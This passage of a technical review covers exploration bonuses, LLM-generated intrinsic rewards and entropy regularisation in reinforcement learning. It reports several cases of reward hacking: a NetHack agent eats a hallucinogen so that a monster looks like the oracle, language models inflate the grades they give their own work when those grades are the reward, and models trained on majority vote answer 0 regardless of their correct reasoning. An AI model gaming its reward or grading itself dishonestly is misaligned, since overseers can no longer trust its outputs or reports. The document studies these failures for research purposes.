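Whether a bonus fades depends on its inputs as well as its formula. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell in one half shows fresh random pixels at each step. It includes a version of RND that receives the agent's coordinates, so a noisy cell becomes familiar as quickly as any other. Another version receives the pixels, so each visit to a noisy cell shows the network a new image, and the bonus can fade only if the network learns to copy its target on random images in general. Inputs also affect count bonuses. Kayal and colleagues found that state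 counts produced the best exploration when agents received a compact description of the grid, but did much worse when agents received images.

### One learner on sixty Atari games

Researchers had often tuned and tested exploration bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* while also changing the learning algorithm and the length of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for every bonus. Rainbow combines DQN with several later improvements, including prioritised replay, which lets the agent train more often on the stored transitions that matter most for learning.

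They tried RND, ICM and two forms of pseudo-count, which use a statistical model of past images to estimate how often the agent has seen something like the current one. For comparison, they ran Rainbow with ordinary ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights without changing the reward. Each agent normally trained for 200 million frames, and the training curves average five runs.

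On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game used to tune their coefficients, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. But on six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and ε-greedy was clearly better on *Gravitar*. Over the full set of 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by a roughly equal amount, and only NoisyNets gave a significant improvement overall.

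The effects were uneven, as the scores after 50 million frames show. These six games are among the more extreme cases. CTS is one of the two pseudo-counts.

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 |
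| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |

RND reduced the agent's score by two thirds in *Chopper Command* but did not reduce it in *Robotank*. CTS reduced the score in *Robotank* but not in *Chopper Command*. Every bonus in the table lowers the score in at least one game, and a bonus's effect in one game is weak evidence of its effect in another.

Neither the choice of coefficients nor the length of training explained these results. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned CTS and RND again on five other games, in case the original coefficients suited only *Montezuma's Revenge*, and got much the same outcome. They also extended training to a billion frames, in case the agents needed more experience. On the games with sparse rewards, most scores levelled off or fell, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* only RND gained from the extra training.

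An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), attributes the harm to bonuses "skewing the reward landscape". According to that paper, NoisyNets gives steadier results because it trains on the real game reward rather than a proxy. The later paper adds that the bonuses may have helped so little because Rainbow already provides some of the same benefit. If prioritised replay shows the agent a rare but important transition many times, the agent has less need of a bonus that sends it back to the same place.

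That would make the value of a bonus depend on the learning algorithm. The experiment could not test this because every agent used Rainbow. The scores also do not show what went wrong in a particular game. An agent that scored 5 points in *Robotank* may have sought novelty instead of points, or the changing bonus may have made its value estimates too unstable to learn from.

### Measuring where agents go

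Kayal and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of bonuses, including the one by Ali Taïga and colleagues, judged them by return alone. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also recorded where the agents went. They trained PPO on five small MiniGrid maps, with ten runs for each combination of map and bonus. The bonuses were state counts, ICM and maximum entropy, which rewards the agent for the randomness of its policy. Agents trained without a bonus served as the baseline.

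After training, each agent moved around for 5,000 steps on each of ten versions of its map. For every cell (i, j), let S be the number of steps that an agent with a bonus spent there and S′ the number for the baseline. The policy divergence is

D = (1/N) Σ |S(i,j) − S′(i,j)|

where N is the total of 5,000 steps. D is 0 if both agents divided their time between cells in the same way, and 2 if they had no cell in common. Half of D is the share of steps that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. The averages for the four maps on which most agents learned the task were:

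| Map | State counts | Maximum entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RedBlueDoors-8x8 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

FourRooms gives the clearest case of distraction. The agent and the goal are placed at random in four connected rooms, so the agent has to search. All three bonuses lowered the average reward, though state counts did so only slightly. None of them increased exploration, since all agents covered about the same share of the map. The baseline agents learned to move from room to room. Agents with ICM or the entropy bonus spent more of their time inside rooms, and early in training they seldom got far from where they started. With the entropy bonus, the divergence of 0.84 means that 42 per cent of steps fell in different places from the baseline's. The drop in reward is stronger evidence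 against the bonuses because the experimenters had tuned β by hand for each map.

On other maps, a large divergence from the baseline did not indicate harm. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, agents with ICM or state counts diverged partly because they performed better. They learned the task in every run and took routes closer to the ideal, while the baseline failed to learn it in two of ten runs. On the largest map, DoorKey-16x16, only agents with state counts learned the task, in four of ten runs.

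Some of the divergence probably comes from ordinary variation between training runs rather than from the bonuses. The highest divergence, 0.99, occurred with the entropy bonus on RedBlueDoors, where β was only 0.000001. With six available actions, entropy can't exceed ln 6, or about 1.79. At a discount of 0.99, the weighted bonus could add at most 0.0002 to a return, unless the software rescaled it first. An amount that small should hardly change which policy is best. State counts had a coefficient of 1 on the same map, but a divergence of only 0.50. Comparing two groups of baseline agents would show how much variation to expect, but Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

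The runs were also short. The paper gives conflicting totals, from 2 to about 20 million frames, while the study by Kayal and colleagues, whose protocol it follows, used 40 million steps. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect that agents with a diminishing bonus, such as state counts, would learn the same policy as the baseline with enough training. Their results therefore describe agents that have not yet reached a final policy, as is true of many agents in practice.

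### A detour that success rates hardly show

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, placed two learners, PPO with an RND bonus and Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL), beside a source of noise. SGCRL receives a goal state but no reward from the environment. It learns a representation (a list of numbers) for each state, so that states that tend to follow one another have similar representations. The agent heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first, nearly every state's representation resembles the goal's. As the agent passes through a region without finding the goal, the resemblance there declines and the agent moves on.

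The test took place in an 11 × 11 maze with four rooms, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The agent's state included a third coordinate, which the environment drew at random between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and kept at zero in the other rooms. PPO received the goal reward with a weight of 2 and the RND bonus with a weight of 1, equivalent to a β of 0.5. The results average at least five runs of 300,000 steps.

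Without noise, PPO with RND reached the goal in 90 per cent of episodes and SGCRL in 98 per cent. With noise, success fell by about 11 per cent for PPO with RND and 8 per cent for SGCRL. These drops were small, but the PPO agent spent two to four times as large a share of each episode in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent, and continued to do so after finding the goal.

The two results are compatible because an episode counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any point. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and the goal is 20 steps away. An agent that goes straight there succeeds, and so does one that first spends 30 steps in front of the noise. The success rate falls only when the detour leaves too little time to reach the goal. With a shorter time limit, the same habit could turn most successes into failures. A discounted return would reflect more of the delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward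 of 1 is worth 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.61 after 50. Even a discounted return would not reflect a detour through a dangerous place if it took no extra time.

Coverage shows the same pattern as time. The random coordinate increased the number of distinct cells from 121 to 371, as expected if the noisy room had 25 cells with 11 possible values each. PPO with RND visited 91 per cent of the 371 cells, or about 338. At most 96 of those can be outside the noisy room, so the agent must have visited at least 242 of the 275 combinations inside it. SGCRL visited 36 per cent, or about 134. In the maze without noise, SGCRL covered more cells than PPO with RND (90 per cent against 82), so a general tendency to explore less does not explain its lower coverage in the noisy maze.

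RND's bonus should eventually fade here, because the random values come from a limited range that the trained network can learn. The agent's continued visits suggest that 300,000 steps were not enough. In a companion test without the randomness, the agent could move freely along the third dimension and learn about the places it reached. Places above the bottom layer were of no use for the task, because the start and the goal both lay on that layer. PPO with RND explored 65 per cent of this space and SGCRL 40 per cent.

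When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the SGCRL agent visited the patch frequently and often detoured through it even on successful trips to the real goal. The agent's internal signal was fairly robust to random noise but not to direct manipulation of the representations behind it.

### What a fixed algorithm leaves open

Bastankhah and colleagues changed both the learner and the reward. SGCRL has no added bonus and, unlike PPO, learns from stored experience. Any of these differences may explain its shorter stay in the noisy room. The other experiments each varied the bonus under a single algorithm, PPO or Rainbow, so they cannot show how a different algorithm would have behaved with the same faulty reward.

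Comparing scores across papers does not show whether the choice of learner matters. With RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO reached 8,152 points and Rainbow about 5,000. But PPO trained on 1.97 billion frames and Rainbow on 200 million, and the Rainbow agents used the bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it. On *James Bond*, Chen and colleagues found that RND lowered PPO's score, whereas Rainbow scored 633 with RND and 601 without it after 50 million frames. These two experiments differed in their coefficients as well as their learners, so the contrast is at most a hint that the learner matters.

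The evidence on the choice of bonus is firmer. PPO agents whose bonuses differed only in the prediction target scored 400 and 8,152 points. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents with PPO and SAC, reports a bonus that works equally well with and without a noisy TV. A comparable test of the learning algorithm would give at least two algorithms the same bonus and noise source, tune β with equal care for each, and record how long the agents stay at the noise and whether they finish the task.

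## Intrinsic rewards produced by language models

Novelty and prediction-error bonuses measure how unfamiliar a situation is, not whether it is useful. Language models train on text that contains much knowledge about what is useful, for example that a key may open a locked door, so some researchers use a language model's preferences to build an intrinsic reward for a separate agent. Others train a language model on a reward computed from its own outputs, such as its confidence in an answer. This second kind of reward often replaces the task reward entirely, so training does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

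### Motif: preferences as a reward

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduced an intrinsic reward for *NetHack*, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The game generates a new dungeon for each game and shows a short message, such as "The door opens", on 10 to 20 per cent of screens. The method has three steps.

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares about 500,000 pairs of messages from recorded games. For each pair it picks the message that suggests more progress, or neither.
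2. A small network learns from these choices to give each message m a score u(m). It models the probability that Llama 2 prefers message a to message b as e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being the preferred message.
3. An agent learns to play with these scores as its reward, either alone or together with a task reward. The scoring network stays fixed while the agent learns.

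Before the agent uses the scores, Klissarov and colleagues subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and set every score below the median to zero. They then divide each score by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the reward for the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh, so repeating a message endlessly gives only about 1.2 times the reward of seeing it once. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that were unusable with its available actions.

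The learning algorithm was PPO with an entropy term and a clipping range of 0.1 for the probability ratio. An agent trained only on the preference reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score. It also played more like a person. The player starts with a pet, which the score-trained agent killed in 99 per cent of games because this earned points, compared with 33 per cent for the agent trained on the preference reward.

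### The hallucinated oracle

In another task, the agent must find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent receives a task reward of 50 when the oracle's symbol appears next to it on the screen. Klissarov and colleagues weighted the task reward by 10 and the preference reward by 0.1, equivalent to a β of 0.01. Finding the oracle therefore earned a weighted reward of 500, while a message scoring one standard deviation above the mean earned 0.1 the first time it appeared.

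An agent with only the task reward never found the oracle, and neither did an agent with only the preference reward. The agent trained on the sum passed the task's check in about 30 per cent of episodes, but it almost never went below the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the yellow mold and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters take on the appearance of characters from elsewhere in the game.
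3. Stay near another monster without attacking it until it happens to look like the oracle.

The agent hacked the task reward, not the preference reward. The task's check depends on the symbols on the screen, and the agent changed those symbols by eating a hallucinogen. This is input tampering, like the bucket in the tomato environment. The preference reward taught the agent to survive and fight for long enough to do this. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the agent with only the task reward also had the incentive, but it never became competent enough to pursue it.

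Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where an agent's behaviour is aligned when it optimises either of two rewards alone but misaligned when it optimises their sum. The description fits the preference reward better than the task reward. The agent with only the task reward made no progress on the task, so its failure to cheat is weak evidence that its reward was sound. A more skilful agent might have found the same trick without any intrinsic reward. Still, the result matters to designers who trust the extrinsic reward, because adding an intrinsic reward with no obvious fault exposed a loophole in the task reward that earlier training had not revealed.

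The outcome changed when the prompt for Llama 2 was reworded with nearly the same meaning. The new prompt asked for a comment on uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the resulting reward, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The two prompts led to no significant difference in performance on the game score, so a designer who compared them only on that task would not have expected such different behaviour here.

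Counting only encounters in which the agent was not hallucinating also closed the loophole. The agent trained on both rewards still found the oracle under this check, though less often. All these agents used PPO, and its ratio clipping and entropy term did not prevent the trick. The experiment does not show whether another algorithm would have missed it.

### Models that grade their own answers

A language model can produce its own reward most directly by grading its own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when this grade determines the reward. Wireheading means tampering with a reward.

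Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained with REINFORCE on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second condition, the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

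If a model's reward is the grade it gives its own answers, it can always give itself a 1. If honest grades would average at most some r below 1, grading honestly reduces its reward by at least 1 − r per round on average. The policy that maximizes reward therefore always gives the top grade, however good or bad the answer is.

On summarisation, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. When grades determined the reward, inflation was about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on film reviews. When the model's grades did not affect the reward, inflation fell to about 0.55 on summarisation and was close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

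Decoupling the grade from the reward thus removed about 0.37 of the inflation on summarisation. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret because the external score for this task is ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words and score well below 1, so a high grade does not always mean the model is overconfident. Comparing the two conditions avoids most of this problem because both use the same scale and the same request for a grade.

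When its grade was the reward, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat correct answers and high grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do much of the arithmetic and training did not destroy that ability.

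### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers to train language models to reason. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. The model writes several answers to each question, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped probability ratio and adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training.

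Training by internal feedback keeps such an algorithm but replaces the check for correctness with a signal from the model itself. In their method Intuitor, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty:

rᵢ = the average over all tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

A token is a word or part of a word, p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and U is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL divergence measures how much p and U differ. The reward is zero when p equals U and rises as the model gives more tokens a very low probability. Other confidence rewards favor low entropy or a high probability for the whole answer.

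Majority voting rewards agreement between a model's answers. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. *TTRL* (2025) applies this to unlabelled test questions, which is why the method is called test-time reinforcement learning.

At first, these rewards can work almost as well as rewards based on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows its percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500, and on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code.

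| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward raised the model's scores to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 61.8 per cent on its mathematics test after ten updates. Further training did not improve either score.

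Part of the early gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Training with self-certainty raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, largely because the model had previously responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes most of the early improvement in its experiments to instruction following. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

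### Why confidence helps at first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early gains and the later failures by the same mechanism, which they call sharpening. Training on these rewards strengthens the preferences that the model already has. For majority voting, let p be the probability of the most common answer and λ the weight of the penalty for leaving the current policy. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives that answer the probability

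p′ = p e^(1/λ) / (p e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

Each step multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/λ). Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right one 35 per cent and various others the rest. With an illustrative λ of 1, the wrong answer rises to 64 per cent after one step and 83 per cent after two, while the right answer falls to 21 and then 10 per cent. If the right answer had been the most common at the start, it would have gained in the same way.

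Real updates move the model only part of the way to p′, but He and colleagues prove that repeated updates still lead it to give the initial majority answer every time, provided that the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability. The reward therefore helps on questions where the initial majority answer is right and does harm where it is wrong.

They also used a confidence reward to train a model on each of 25 mathematics problems separately. In 22 cases, the training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. The effect on other questions was less predictable. Training on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on.

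### When the gains reverse

Longer training usually reverses the gains, but the turning point varies widely. Zhang and colleagues, who used self-certainty and two entropy rewards, found that accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases below its starting level, although one model specialised in mathematics kept improving. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also specialised in mathematics. On a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers continued to improve.

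Batch size does not explain this gap. Each update used 1,024 answers in the first study and 512 in the second, so the turning points came after about 20,000 and at least 200,000 answers. The studies also used different rewards, models and learning algorithms; Shafayat and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE instead of GRPO. Reversal therefore occurs with both algorithms, but with so many other differences between the studies, it is impossible to tell from these results which algorithm delays it longer.

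He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers per question and penalty for leaving the reference policy, for five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to worse performance. Even when they combined the most stable settings, collapse came after about 1,000 updates. Each type of reward had a typical way of failing:

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
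| Low entropy | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Majority vote | Slow decline in accuracy |

A reward based on the probability of an answer favors short answers, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has one of about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this preference, but then the model can raise its reward by adding text that is easy to predict, such as repetitions.

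Majority voting has a simpler loophole, because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model produced almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 updates on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned the full reward, so the model had learned to ignore its own correct reasoning.

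On very small sets of questions, training with majority voting may stop changing the model before it does this damage. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition and saw no collapse. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Once all its answers to a question agree, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from that question. In a large set, the model's answers to some questions still differ, so training keeps pushing it towards giving the same answer to every question.

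### Frozen and co-trained scorers

A frozen scorer stays the same throughout training, while a co-trained scorer changes along with the model that earns the reward. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using self-certainty as the reward. When the original model served as a frozen scorer, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score but made its answers much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current model scored its own answers.

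Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite for majority voting. They used the original model's majority answer to each question as a fixed label, and training on these labels was stable. When the votes instead came from the model as it trained, training reached about the same accuracy at its peak but later collapsed.

The two results are compatible because the experimenters froze different things. A frozen scorer evaluates any text, so a model can keep searching for text that the scorer overrates, whereas a frozen label allows only one correct answer per question. If a model answers 0 to every question, live voting rewards it every time, but stored labels reward it only where the label is 0. The model still learns the wrong answer when a stored label is wrong, but it cannot make the labels less accurate.

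Co-training also did not make self-certainty safe in general. When Zhao and colleagues applied their original settings to models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training collapsed at the start. The 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve a problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question stabilized training. The stable runs were also fairly short, with at most two passes through the data in the comparisons they report.

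The training method also mattered. Zhao and colleagues compared GRPO with direct optimisation, which changes the model's weights in whatever direction raises self-certainty fastest. Direct optimisation improved accuracy at first but then led to collapse, whereas GRPO remained stable. Under GRPO, self-certainty only determines which of the sampled answers gain probability. Raising the score of every answer to a question by the same amount has no effect, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average, whereas direct optimisation rewards such a general rise in confidence. GRPO's advantage may not last, however. Zhang and colleagues also used it with self-certainty on the same training problems, and accuracy declined after about 20 updates.

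## Stochastic policies and entropy regularisation

The basic argument that stochastic policies are less exposed to faulty rewards concerns how often an agent acts on an error. If an error makes a bad action look slightly better than the right one, an agent that always takes the best-looking action will take the bad one every time, while an agent that spreads its probability over several actions will take it only some of the time. Theorems support a version of this argument, but they guarantee little once the error is large compared with the amount of randomness.

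### Where the randomness enters

Some algorithms use randomness only to explore. A DQN agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time still learns action values from the faulty reward, so it ranks the bad action first. If the designer switches off the random moves after training, the agent takes the bad action every time. Exploration noise can also help an agent find a loophole it would otherwise miss.

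Other algorithms, such as PPO and A2C, learn a stochastic policy that outputs action probabilities. Maximising reward does not require these probabilities to stay spread out, because a fully observed environment with a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. The randomness may therefore disappear during training.

An entropy bonus in the objective, as in SAC, gives the agent a lasting reason to stay random. For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy is the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/τ). τ is the temperature, written as α in the SAC formula. At a low temperature the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest r, and at a high temperature it chooses almost uniformly among the actions. Most of the theory concerns this kind of randomness.

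### A guarantee against limited errors

An entropy bonus is a special case of a penalty for leaving a reference policy π₀. The penalised objective is

E_π[r] − τ KL(π, π₀)

where E_π is the average over actions drawn from π, and KL(π, π₀) is the average under π of log(π(a)/π₀(a)). If π₀ takes each of n actions equally often, the KL divergence equals ln n minus the entropy of π. The penalty and the bonus then differ by a constant at each step, and they favour the same policy unless the agent can change how long an episode lasts.

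Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that a policy that is optimal for a penalised objective is also optimal, with no penalty, for a different reward. That reward comes from a game in which an imagined adversary tries to minimise the agent's best achievable return but is itself penalised for changing the original reward. For SAC, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of a cut. With two actions and τ = 1, the penalty is 0.86 for cutting one action's reward by 1 and 9.5 for cutting it by 3.

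Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a limit on what the adversary may do. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the specified reward r(a) overstates the true reward, so that the true reward is r − Δ. For a KL penalty, the adversary can choose any Δ for which

E_π₀[exp(Δ/τ)] ≤ 1

in every state. Within this set, the policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised objective.

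For a single decision, a short derivation gives a bound that covers errors outside the set as well.

1. Let Z = E_π₀[exp(Δ/τ)], and define a new policy q(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) / Z. This is the reference policy tilted towards the actions whose reward is overstated.
2. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(π, q) ≥ 0. Writing it out gives KL(π, π₀) − E_π[Δ]/τ + log Z ≥ 0.
3. Rearranging, E_π[Δ] ≤ τ KL(π, π₀) + τ log Z. The left side is the amount by which the policy's apparent return exceeds its true return.

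Subtracting this from the apparent return gives

true return ≥ E_π[r] − τ KL(π, π₀) − τ log E_π₀[exp(Δ/τ)]

The first two terms are the objective the algorithm already maximises. The third depends on the error, the temperature and the reference policy, but not on π. Training with the penalty therefore finds the policy with the highest guarantee of this form, even though the algorithm has no information about where the error lies.

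### A trap in numbers

Take a single choice between two actions. The task action shows a reward of 1.0 and is worth 1.0. The other action is a trap that shows 1.2 and is worth nothing. A deterministic maximiser chooses the trap and earns 0. A softmax policy with a uniform reference takes the task action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.2/τ))

which is also its true return. The table gives this return at three temperatures. It also shows what happens if the trap displays 11 instead of 1.2, and if there is no trap, so that the second action shows 0 and is worth 0.

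| Policy | Trap shows 1.2 | Trap shows 11 | No trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Softmax, τ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

When the trap displays a reward of 1.2 and τ = 1, the penalised objective is 1.105 and the error term is 0.770, so the inequality guarantees a true return of about 0.33. The policy earns 0.45. Lowering τ to 0.1 reduces the guarantee to about 0.01. If the trap instead displays a reward of 11, the policy at τ = 1 takes the task action about once in 22,000 choices. Restoring the true return to 0.45 would require a temperature of 50, at which the agent barely distinguishes a reward of 1 from a reward of −1.

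The softmax policy always gives the trap more probability than the task action, because the trap looks better, so its return on the trap problem never exceeds the 0.5 expected from choosing between the two actions at random. All the protection comes from the reference policy, and learning from the reward makes the agent do worse. A uniform reference also protects only weakly if many actions lead to the trap. With nine such actions and one task action, the return at τ = 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.08.

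Brekelmans and colleagues' formula for the worst case shows that the imagined adversary is mild. It subtracts τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) from each action's reward, which makes all the rewards equal. In the example with τ = 1, it lowers the trap's reward from 1.2 to 1.105 and raises the task action's from 1.0 to 1.105. The policy is thus optimal against an adversary that takes about 0.1 off the trap's reward, whereas the real error in that reward is 1.2.

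A loophole also does not fit the limited set, because the constraint forces the adversary to balance reward cuts for some actions with increases for others. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world with 5 points for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving onto it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. An error that inflates some rewards and understates none always breaks the constraint, since the average of exp(Δ/τ) then exceeds 1. The inequality still holds for such an error, but only after subtracting the third term.

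### When small errors add up

Over many steps, the effect of the temperature depends on its size relative to differences in long-run value, which can be much larger than the error at any one step. In the noisy-TV example with β = 0.1, the screen gives a weighted bonus of only 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching for ever is worth 5 and walking to the goal is worth 0.82. If the agent makes one softmax choice between these two plans, it heads for the goal 1.5 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and practically never at τ = 0.1.

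Raising the temperature is also a blunt way to limit the damage from intrinsic rewards, because it weakens the influence of both rewards, while lowering β weakens only the intrinsic one. If the extrinsic reward is the true one, the error Δ is βrᵢ, so it shrinks in proportion to β. Suppose the trap's 1.2 consists entirely of a weighted bonus. Halving β reduces it to 0.6, and a deterministic agent then takes the task action every time, which no change in temperature alone can achieve.

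### Maximum-entropy learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning refers to methods that, like SAC, add entropy to the return. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's return under the worst reward in a certain set around the specified one. They suggest this could be useful when the reward is learned or misspecified.

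They tested it on four simulated control tasks, scoring each policy on the worst reward in its set, which is r − log π(a|s). Maximum-entropy and standard learning both earned the ordinary reward, but only the maximum-entropy policies did well on the worst-case one. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the maximum-entropy policies were scored on the objective they were trained to maximise. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case score is the maximum-entropy objective with an entropy weight of 1.

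Their experiments on changed environments are more informative. In one, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters then searched for the hole displacement that would most harm each policy's performance. With displacements of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. In a similar pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient withstood large disturbances. But these agents were trained on a correct reward, and their environment changed only after training. If an intrinsic reward is faulty during training, the agent may learn many ways to reach the states it wrongly rewards.

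The form of the guarantee is also in dispute. Eysenbach and Levine write that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and that designers should train it on a more pessimistic reward instead. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to the use of plain entropy. When the number of actions is finite, −log π(a|s) is never negative, so the worst-case reward is never lower than the original, and the policy is robust only to increases. If divergence from a uniform policy is used instead, the set of rewards the policy is robust to also includes reductions and the training reward itself. The optimal policy is usually the same with either measure, so the correction changes what a designer may infer from the mathematics but usually not how the agent behaves.

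*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) makes the strongest claims for entropy. It proves that for any set of possible true rewards, there is a training reward for which the maximum-entropy policy does as well as possible against the worst of them. The proof sets that training reward to log π*(a|s), where π* is the robust policy the designer was looking for. Constructing the reward this way requires solving the robust problem first, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that entropy will fix a given novelty bonus.

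### Quantilisation

Softmax lets a sufficiently inflated reward overcome any reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, which avoids this weakness. A quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction of a trusted base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the method as a compromise between imitating demonstrations and optimising the proxy.

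A 0.1-quantiliser samples from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution, so any action is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. If actions can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantiliser, the factor is 100.

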